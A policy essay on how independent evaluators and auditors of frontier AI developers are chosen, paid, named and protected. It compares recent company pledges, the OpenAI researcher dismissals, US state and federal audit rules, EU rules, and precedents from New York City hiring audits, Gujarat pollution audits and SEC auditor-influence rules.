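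Much of this lobbying is public. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that he had met a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, to support its provision for organisations that would check AI companies' safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also backed two Californian bills on such organisations and on a register of AI auditors, though OpenAI formally endorsed them only on the day the governor signed them, too late to affect their content. Publicly, these companies were asking for more auditing, but their support doesn't show whether they also asked lawmakers to weaken any of the details.

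Evaluators also come under political attack. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI. Critics can find such ties in an evaluator's published lists of staff and donors. Asking who funds an evaluator is reasonable, but a company or politician can use the answer to dismiss a report without addressing its evidence.

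### What the companies have promised since September

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that his company would do the same.

On 29 September President Trump presented a one-page agreement at a White House lunch, and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed it. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The agreement is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". In October CNBC reported that it was still unclear how evaluators would be funded, how much access they would have and how they would report.

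Anthropic has given the most detail. It began with Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, was to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had also started receiving "employee-like access". The table lists the terms announced by mid-October.

| Evaluator | Access | Who pays | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
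| Accenture, at Anthropic | Employee-like | Anthropic | No standard yet for how to report |
| METR, at Anthropic | Employee-like | METR takes no money from AI companies | METR publishes its results |
| Assessors at OpenAI, not yet named | Embedded, details to follow | Not announced | Not announced |

Evaluators with the same kind of access can thus have very different incentives. Anthropic could end Accenture's contract, and Accenture has a separate business arrangement to promote companies' use of Anthropic's products. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from a pool or from governments. METR has no fee to lose, but Anthropic could still withdraw METR's access.

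Embedded assessors should be harder to mislead than testers who get a model for four days, because they can see how the company works from week to week. But they also share offices, and perhaps lunches, with the people they assess, and they will depend on those people to explain what the documents mean and to mention problems that nobody has written down.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown of AI development. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had called for such a slowdown in July.

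The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* gives the most complete version of both sides' accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

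Balesni wrote that, in his final call, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the researchers' public letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

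OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, her access to an executive's email. She replied that she had needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. All three believed that these reasons were pretexts.

OpenAI denied this. It said its investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo OpenAI gave NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

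The two accounts partly overlap. If the misconduct went "beyond" the work with an outside group, then OpenAI apparently objected to something about that work. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether that was the real reason for dismissing them. OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled, possibly for legal reasons. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, but without those details, outsiders can't tell whether that is what happened here.

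In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its safety staff talk openly with outside researchers. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The research leader wrote in the memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations.

On 9 October OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts with third-party safety assessors" and would give details in the coming weeks. Balesni had worried that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI therefore had not stopped all such work from being published, but the test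 may have taken place before the dismissals, so it is weak evidence of how freely OpenAI's staff talk to METR now.

### The people who answer an evaluator's questions

The Hugging Face report publicly named the investigators, but they worked for other organisations. OpenAI could dismiss only its own employees, including the man whose job was to answer the investigators' questions. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals, the case shows that an evaluator's informants inside the company can be more exposed than the evaluator.

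Evaluators need these informants because an outsider at a large company doesn't know which logs exist, which test gave a strange result or which manager ignored a warning. An employee can quickly point this out. If employees are afraid to speak, the evaluator may not realise that anything is missing, and the developer gets a more favourable report even though nobody pressured the evaluator.

Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that their personal phones would be searched for messages to outsiders. He has an interest in the dispute, and nobody has independently confirmed how common these fears are. But his account can make employees more careful even if they don't believe all of it, because when they can't tell which conversation led to a colleague losing his job, the safest choice is to have fewer conversations.

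Hiding these employees' names from their own company might protect them, though hiding the evaluators' names would not. This anonymity can help only if enough people could have provided the information. If five people knew about a failed test and an evaluator asks about it, the company has only five suspects, and it can check its email system and door records. An evaluator could wait until 50 people know, or ask for a large batch of documents so that nobody can tell which one matters. Neither method could have protected Korbak, because OpenAI had appointed him as the contact.

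### What anonymity could do here

As in other audits, the developer usually knows who is evaluating it. Code names probably wouldn't hide the evaluators, because the developer's engineers would still meet them and the field is so small that somebody would recognise a former colleague. METR names 25 technical staff on its website. Even if METR removed the list, anyone who follows the field could guess most of the names.

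Anonymity could protect evaluators better against outsiders, such as a developer's investors or political opponents of AI regulation. As with China's hidden panels, an outsider who doesn't know the names has to approach more people and is more likely to be reported. If three of METR's 25 technical staff are assessing a model and each approach again carries a 2% risk of being reported, an outsider who approaches all 25 has about a 40% chance of being reported, compared with about 6% for approaching only the three. But the developer has the strongest interest in the verdict, and it already knows the three names.

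Evaluators can stay anonymous to the developer when they test a product that anyone can buy. A tester could open an ordinary account, and the company couldn't give that account special treatment. But the tester would see only what customers see. The Hugging Face investigators needed internal records, and most of the work promised since September concerns unreleased models and the companies' own procedures.

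Secrecy about who wrote what may be more useful. A team can sign its report jointly, as the FDA's reviewers now do, so the developer has to guess who made the harshest criticism. If there are only three authors, the developer might guess correctly, particularly if just one is an expert on the disputed point. Joint signing also doesn't protect the organisation's access, since the developer can withdraw it from the whole team.

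Hiding evaluators' names from the public would also hide their conflicts of interest. NPR could point out that Accenture had other business with Anthropic because the two companies had named each other. Readers can likewise check whether a report's named author used to work for the developer. If the author is anonymous, readers have to trust that the evaluator or the developer has checked.

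## What do AI audit rules make public, and whom do they name?

From 2028, every audit report on a large AI developer in Illinois must list the people who worked on it, so the auditors won't be anonymous. Few other AI audit rules require this. Some require only the audit firm's name, and some don't require any names. In California, a company can commission an audit and keep the whole report private.

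### What an Illinois audit report contains

The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. An auditor then checks whether the developer keeps its own promises. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also explain the auditor's methods and disclose any conflicts of interest on the audit team.

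The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good, so a developer that promises little in it could get a clean report on a dangerous model.

The developer publishes the report and decides what to black out. It may do this to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Privacy isn't on the list, so a developer can't remove the auditors' names just because the auditors want to stay out of the news. It might still argue that a privacy law requires removing them or, if someone has threatened the auditors, that public safety does. It could also try calling the names a trade secret, much as the FDA did with the names of the officials who signed its refusal letters.

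The state gets the same redacted report as the public, and officials who ask for access also get a redacted version. The act exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain some. But the audit provisions give officials no right to demand an unredacted report. Unless officials get one some other way, only the developer and its auditor can compare the full report with the published version.

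### The federal bill and its second kind of audit

In July 2026 Republican and Democratic members of Congress introduced a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would create two kinds of audit. The first, an annual compliance audit, copies the Illinois terms almost word for word, including the list of personnel and the lead auditor's signature. Unlike the Illinois terms, the bill would require a developer that redacts its published report to send an unredacted copy to the Commerce Department.

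The second applies only to developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. They would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, not just whether the developer follows them, and would report at least every six months. It would also have to describe any important limits on what it was allowed to see.

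The licensed organisation would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes to the final version before officials saw it. If federal or participating state officials thought the developer had blacked out too much of the published report, they could ask the Commerce Department to review the redactions, and it would have 30 days to decide.

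The rules for this second kind of audit are stricter about findings but require less disclosure of names. The lead partner must sign the report, certifying that it is accurate and omits nothing material. But the bill doesn't require a list of the team, and it allows redactions to protect personal information. The government would get the lead partner's name, email address and telephone number, but these might be redacted from the public version. A large developer's routine compliance audit could therefore name every junior auditor, even if the public version of the more searching assessment named only the firm.

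The licence also gives the organisation a reason to be frank. The government must revoke it if a model the organisation verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organisation had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. Softening a finding to please a client could therefore put the organisation out of business. The strength of this incentive depends on whether anyone would discover the failure, and the bill also protects licensed organisations from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

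### California registers the auditors and leaves the reports private

Neither California's main law on frontier developers, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), nor New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California added two laws about auditors in September 2026, but the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no company has to hire an auditor to develop or sell AI in the state. Some news coverage nevertheless described the laws as requiring audits, including CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

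SB 813 lets the state recognise expert auditors as independent verification organisations. The company they assess may pay them at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each organisation must report annually to the state on its methods and on changes in its funding, but doesn't have to publish what it found at any company. The law doesn't mention the names of individual auditors.

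The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register. From 2029, only auditors on the register may sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws. Auditors register under a business name, and the public can report misconduct by registered auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), the governor later ordered the state to open the register during 2027. The register will show which firms audit AI, but not which companies they audited or what they found. Each audit report, with a signed and dated statement, goes to the audited company.

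Two of AB 1405's safeguards weakened as it went through the legislature. In a version the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, every auditor had to sign the statement. Earlier versions also banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while working on the audit, according to the official summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Lobbying may explain these changes, or lawmakers may have worried that strict rules would leave too few auditors.

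SB 813 also gives companies a reason to want an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Lawyers aren't sure how courts will treat this. The provision refers to having an audit, not passing one, so a company might hope the audit will help its defence even if the auditor found serious problems.

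A third Californian law does make audits compulsory, for companies that run companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 (Mondaq, *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*, 2026). An independent auditor must check how the company protects children, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury (text of the law in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*). The state's attorney general can obtain the report for cause but must keep it confidential (CalMatters, *SB 1119*). The public may therefore never learn the lead auditor's name.

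### Europe's platform audits and its panel of experts

Since 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required very large online platforms, such as Facebook and TikTok, to pay for an independent audit every year. The first reports appeared in late 2024. For each obligation, the auditor gives a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A platform that can't avoid criticism altogether can still argue for the middle verdict.

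A platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential information and anything that would endanger security or harm its users, but regulators get the complete version and the reasons for each removal. This lets them check the redactions, which Illinois officials can't easily do. The act requires the report to name the audit firm, and the European Commission's template also has a place for the name and role of each team member.

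The EU's rules for the most capable AI models rely less on audits. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to have outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The developer reports to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary if needed to assess or reduce the risk. The code doesn't require the summary to name the evaluators.

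A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. Each expert has to make a public declaration of interests, so their names are public. But the declarations don't show who argued for what, as was the case with EFSA's experts before the 2015 judgment. Someone who wanted to know which expert had opposed an alert would probably have to show a need for the name, as EFSA's critics did.

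The table compares these rules.

| Rule | Who must have an audit | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the public gets | Who may redact | Who is named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | The developer | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | The developer, with reasons; privacy isn't a listed ground | Everyone on the audit; lead auditor signs |
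| FRONTIER Act (bill), compliance audit | Large frontier developers, yearly | The developer | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | The developer, with reasons; Commerce Department gets a full copy | Everyone on the audit; lead auditor signs |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), licensed verifier | The very largest developers, at least every six months | The developer hires a licensed organisation; no detailed terms on fees | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | The developer, with reasons, including privacy; officials can seek a review | Lead partner signs, but the name may be redacted; no team list |
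| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | The company, if it wants an audit | A register of auditors, but no duty to publish reports | No public report to redact | Registered auditors; SB 813 doesn't mention individuals |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No audit | No audit report | No audit report | Nobody |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines, yearly | The platform | Report within three months | The platform; regulators get a full copy | Audit firm; template also asks for the team |
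| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it, with exceptions | The developer | A summary, where needed | The developer | Nobody |

The company chooses its auditor in all of these audits, so an auditor under a strict disclosure rule still hopes to get next year's contract.

### What employers did in New York City

None of the American rules for frontier developers has produced a compulsory audit yet, but New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. Employers that use it to help choose candidates must commission an independent check for bias by race and sex, and publish the results. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, draws on interviews with more than a dozen auditors and other experts about how the requirement worked.

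By March 2024, researchers could find only about 20 published audits in a city with some 200,000 employers. Many employers don't use this kind of software, so most of the missing audits were probably never required. But auditors told interviewers that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Some published reports were later taken offline.

The ratio that employers had to publish helps to explain their reluctance. An auditor divides the rate at which the software selects one group by the rate for the group with the highest rate. In an audit done for the broadcaster NBC, 41% of Native American or Alaska Native men got a high enough score, compared with 51% of Asian men. The auditor reported a ratio of 0.82, and rounding in the percentages can account for the small difference. By long-standing convention, American regulators look more closely at ratios below 0.8.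 An interviewee who had worked for a software vendor said that everyone was scared of publishing a ratio below that level because it was "basically grounds for a lawsuit".

An employer with a ratio of 0.7 could choose between a possible fine for hiding it and a possible lawsuit for publishing it. The fines were $500 to $1,500 a day, or about $180,000 to $550,000 for a full year. Even so, some auditors said their clients were waiting to see whether the city would enforce the law at all. If employers with bad results were the most likely to hide them, the published audits made hiring software look fairer than it was, though nobody can tell by how much without the missing reports.

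Large employers and software vendors had also lobbied the city over the law before the first audit took place. The city then narrowed its definition of the software that needed an audit and put the duty on employers instead of vendors. Employers could then say that their software didn't need an audit because a person always made the final decision. One interviewee described clients who simply announced that the law didn't apply to them.

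Auditors liked having a standard test, and the law led some companies to improve their practices more widely. The test also left little room to bargain over wording, since an auditor can't easily report 0.7 as 0.8. But the data behind an audit can still be poor. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split.

The Illinois act will probably be harder for companies to ignore. Only a handful are large enough to be covered, and from January 2027 each must file an annual statement with the state, so officials will know whose audit report is missing. But the audit reports consist mainly of descriptions and judgements, which a company can try to soften.

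### How a duty to publish moves the pressure

When publication is optional, a company can withhold a harsh report, so it has little reason to pressure the auditor. Some New York employers withheld such reports even though the law required them to publish.

Compulsory publication makes it harder to hide a problem completely, but it can also increase the pressure on auditors, because they choose the exact words that will be published. A company may then be satisfied with a narrower scope, milder wording, a few redactions or another month's delay, all of which an auditor can agree to much more easily than dropping a finding.

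Suppose an Illinois developer has promised in its framework to test every new model for knowledge of biological weapons before its staff use the model widely. An auditor finds that employees were using three of last year's eight models before the tests were finished, one of them for six weeks.

The developer could have avoided this finding by making a vaguer promise in its framework, such as to run tests "at an appropriate stage". It can still change the framework for next year, but it must publish and justify any important change within 30 days.

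The act guarantees the auditor access to everything "reasonably necessary", but the audit provisions don't specify who settles disagreements about what is necessary. If the developer holds back the logs for two of the three models, the auditor will find one late test instead of three. The developer can also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises, which makes it harder to piece together what happened.

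The auditor then writes a draft, and the developer can dispute its wording. The act requires a description only of "material" departures, so the developer can argue that a few weeks' delay wasn't material. Failing that, it can propose replacing "three of eight models" with "a limited number of models". Some of its objections may be right. For example, one of the three models might have been a small update of a model that had already passed, so the correct figure would be two. Outsiders who see only the final report can't tell whether the auditor fixed an error or gave in to the developer.

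The developer may also have more time before it must publish, because its 30 days start when it receives the report and the act doesn't set a deadline for the auditor to deliver it. Two extra rounds of comments could push publication past the launch of a new model or a sale of shares. Under the federal bill, the licensed organisation would have to report at least every six months, and the government would get each report on the same day as the developer.

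After receiving the report, the developer can black out the models' names and the six-week duration, on the grounds that they reveal its development schedule. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why. A reader may then learn that staff used some models before testing was complete, but not for how long.

Finally, the developer writes the summary, which is all that many people will read. It could truthfully say that the auditor found "substantial compliance" and recommended "further improvements to the timing of certain evaluations". The act forbids developers to make materially misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The developer can also publish the summary on the thirtieth day, alongside news likely to draw more attention.

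The finding can be weakened at six points before publication: the promise, the records, the draft, the delivery date, the redactions and the summary. None of these steps requires anyone to lie, and each change may look minor to the person who agrees to it. But if the finding had an 80% chance of getting through each step intact, it would have only about a 26% chance of getting through all six.

Even a weakened finding is worth more than an unpublished one. The developer has to keep the full report for years, so a court or an investigator could later compare it with what the company published. An executive who knows this has a reason not to weaken the published findings too much. The drafts are a bigger problem, because the act doesn't require the developer to keep them. If the developer persuaded the auditor to soften the wording before delivery, the full report will contain the softer version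 too.

### Who should sign once the report is public?

The developer knows its auditors anyway, so the choice affects only what everyone else can check and who else can reach the auditors.

A rule that names only the audit firm protects its staff from angry strangers. It also puts the blame on the organisation that signs the contract and has the most to gain from renewing it. Over several years, readers could notice if a firm's clients kept having accidents soon after clean reports. But quality can vary considerably within one firm, as inspectors from the American audit regulator found in accounting, and the public can't track a careless auditor who moves to a different client. In such a small field, outsiders may also guess the auditors' names.

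Naming the lead auditor as well gives the public one person to hold responsible. As in American accounting, the name may matter little until readers can connect it with an audit that went wrong. The lead auditor then gets all the public anger, but may have had to accept a compromise that the firm's managers negotiated. A single signature also doesn't show whether anyone on the team disagreed.

When the whole team is named, as in Illinois, outsiders can follow the members' careers. If four of the ten people who worked on a favourable audit are employed by the developer two years later, a journalist can find out and ask about it. Readers can also check the conflicts of interest declared in the report and look for undeclared ones. But the list exposes junior staff who may only have checked documents, and recruiters at other AI companies can read it. Some qualified people may refuse the work,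 as some peer reviewers did. The list also doesn't show who wrote what, so readers can't tell who softened a finding or who objected.

Publishing names after a fixed delay, say two years, protects auditors while a dispute is most intense and still lets outsiders see later who went to work for whom. The delay does not protect auditors from the developer, and it postpones the discovery of conflicts of interest. If audits were yearly, the same team could finish three before anyone outside learned that its leader owned shares in the company. A regulator that had the full list from the first day could check for such conflicts, but the public would have to trust it to do so.

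A rule could combine these options by naming the firm and the lead auditor in the report, giving the regulator the whole list before work begins, and publishing the other names two years later. This would probably keep most of the benefit of the Illinois list while sparing junior staff the worst of the attention. It would work less well where the regulator is friendly with the developers, because nobody else could check most of the team for two years.

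The Illinois rule already delays disclosure slightly, because the auditors' names come out with the report, after the audit ends. In the first year, an investor or rival who wants to approach the auditors during their work will have to find them some other way. In the second year, the first year's list will be a good guide to who is on the team, unless the developer has changed auditors.

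## What can protect evaluators besides secrecy?

An AI developer that changes its auditors makes the new team harder for outsiders to find, but it may also be punishing the old team for a harsh report. Hiding auditors' names from the public doesn't prevent this, because the developer still decides whom to hire. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers and the pollution regulator took this decision away from companies and measured whether auditors became more truthful.

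### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered outside audits of highly polluting plants. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. With fees that low, some auditors probably never took the samples.

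The court had tried to keep auditors honest. A firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, each team had to renew its certificate every two years, and the board could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But the plant still chose the next auditor, so a firm known for leniency could find new clients to replace any it lost. The board distrusted the reports and barely checked them.

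The experiment covered all 473 plants in the industrial regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit. In 2009 the researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

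Near the end, the engineers also took readings at plants under the old system. For soot and dust in chimney gases, the auditors had reported 73% of these plants as just below the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it. The engineers found only 19% in that range. The auditors had reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the engineers found 59% above it.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut such false readings by about 80% but didn't end them. Auditors still put 39% of plants just below the limit for soot and dust, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings. Firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms.

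The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, when the average was 191 and the limit was 30, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed plants' behaviour only where the board was likely to act on them.

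Plants in the experiment knew who their auditors were and arranged the dates in advance, so a manager could still have offered a bribe. But the plant couldn't dismiss the auditor, and the auditor knew that an engineer might repeat the reading. The experiment shows that auditors can become much more truthful without secrecy, though it didn't test whether secrecy would have helped further.

The study also can't show which measure mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. Accuracy pay may have mattered, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, with no such jump under the old system. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on one another. A plant could bribe a randomly chosen auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory work would have a reason to invent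 the results.

The regulator later adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), it introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015 but had not introduced the on-site rechecks four years later. India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, then examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Its *Other important issues* describes air readings in these reports that didn't match the regulator's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. Pollution varies from day to day, and this sample included power stations and refineries, so the mismatches don't prove that auditors were lying again. Outsiders couldn't investigate the mismatches because the reports weren't public.

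The reform seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that it cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, though their figure for the cost of reducing pollution covers only equipment. Given more time, auditors might also have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them.

### Who would choose and pay AI auditors?

Brundage and colleagues list several ways to fund auditors without giving the developer control of the money: insurers, pools run by regulators, large business customers, or an industry levy. They don't recommend any one of these because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. In October, Anthropic was still paying Accenture directly.

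*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes a common fund that developers would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum, an organisation of leading developers, would convene its founding members and provide the first money. A common fund would make it harder for a developer to punish an auditor by withholding a fee. But the Forum calls itself "industry-supported" in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), and its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents outside assessments as a possible complement to developers' internal ones. If the Forum also chose the auditors, its members could favour those who were easy on all of them.

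A government that ran the pool could favour auditors who shared its politics. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a body overseeing auditors have varied funding and let several governments appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government can capture it. They also want a substantial share of the board to come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to prevent capture by either. The same safeguards could apply to a pool. A lottery would also help, because the pool's managers could decide only which auditors were good enough to enter the draw.

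Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer that has capped its payout at $500 million has little reason to care whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $100 billion, and auditors are most concerned about the worst AI accidents.

Large developers should be able to afford a thorough audit easily. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that one lasting several months would cost $1 million or more. One million dollars is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which the Illinois act applies. A startup with $5 million in revenue would have to spend a fifth of it, and might decide not to launch its product.

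A shortage of auditors is a bigger problem. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of the most advanced AI. If only three organisations could test a model for biological risks, a developer could stay on good terms with all three and not worry about which one was randomly assigned to it. Those three would also eventually see every developer's secrets.

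Annual draws would also waste expertise, because an auditor needs time to learn how a large company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complicated fields.

Repeating an auditor's work is also harder in AI. An engineer can measure a chimney again ten days later. A second team could rerun a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, if the developer hasn't changed the model. Brundage and colleagues propose that an oversight body repeat some audits. But two honest teams could disagree about whether a company's managers take safety seriously, and nobody has a correct answer to check them against. If auditors earned more for agreeing with the second team, they might write whatever they expected that team to write.

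### If the company still hires the auditor

Where companies keep the right to choose, a law can forbid them to abuse it. A US rule bans a listed company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing its auditor. SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003), which introduced the rule under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, gives examples:

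- bribes, including offers of a future job or of other contracts
- misleading legal advice
- threats to cancel a contract because the auditor objects to the accounts
- attempts to remove a partner for the same reason
- blackmail and physical threats

Trying to influence an auditor improperly can break the rule even if the auditor doesn't give in. The SEC only has to prove that the person should have known their conduct could make the accounts materially misleading, not that they meant to deceive investors. The rule can also cover a customer who sends the auditor a false confirmation at a director's request, or a colleague at the audit firm who presses the auditor to examine less.

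Some commenters on the draft wanted to add undue time pressure and late delivery of information. The SEC agreed that both could count in some circumstances. A similar rule for AI might cover a developer that deliberately left an evaluator too little time, although a developer in a genuine hurry would have a good defence.

The rule's main weakness is that violations are hard to prove. The SEC accepts that companies have many legitimate reasons to replace an auditor, such as price, so it has to show that the company was using the contract to influence the audit. This is hard to do when a company changes auditors without explaining why. Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7242*, only the SEC can enforce the rule in civil proceedings, so an auditor can't sue under it if the SEC stops enforcing it. *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the US Securities Laws* cites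 an analysis suggesting that the SEC's enforcement activity in 2025 was the lowest in ten years, 27% below the year before.

Still, a ban on misleading auditors covers deception that keeping their names secret cannot prevent, because executives can forge documents without knowing who the auditors are. Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup* (2026) describes a case in which the SEC accused former executives of overstating revenue by an average of 27% and fabricating documents or making misstatements to hide this from the auditors.

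A law could also limit a company's power to dismiss its auditor, whatever the reason. It might give an AI auditor a three-year term, for example, and let the developer end it early only with a regulator's consent. Nobody would have to prove why the developer wanted a change. The auditor might still soften its last report in the hope of a second term, so the law would have to forbid second terms or let someone other than the developer decide on them. It would also have to protect the auditor's access, since a developer that can't dismiss its auditor can still stop answering questions. Brundage and colleagues want quick independent mediation for such cases. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions, as financial auditors already do.

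### Waiting periods and registers

A waiting period makes it harder to reward an evaluator with a job. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an accounting firm can't audit a company if certain senior officers of that company worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. A company that hires one of its auditors as finance chief therefore has to find another audit firm for a while. Some commenters told the SEC that the waiting period made a ban on corrupt job offers unnecessary. The SEC disagreed, because an offer that complies with the waiting period can still influence an auditor.

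The delay itself costs the evaluator little. At 5% interest, a job worth $1 million today is still worth about $950,000 if it starts in a year. But the evaluator has to trust the company to keep its promise, and can't sue if it doesn't. A longer wait makes the promise harder to trust and gives the company's managers more time to leave.

Waiting periods can also let secrets go out of date. If Brian Sweet had been required to wait a year before moving from the American audit regulator to KPMG, the inspection list he took with him would have been useless by the time he arrived, although he could still have shared it with the firm during the wait.

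A waiting period leaves fewer people who can do the work. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues would let people who have recently left a developer work on narrow technical questions, as long as somebody else leads the audit. They recognise that the lead auditor might lead in name only while a subcontractor does all the real work, and suggest this is one more reason to make lead auditors sign their findings.

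Another proposal is to create public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. Lead auditors couldn't own shares in the company they audit, and other team members would have to declare theirs. These rules would be awkward to apply in some cases, because many retirement funds hold shares in large AI companies, and a former employee of a private company may not be able to sell their shares at short notice.

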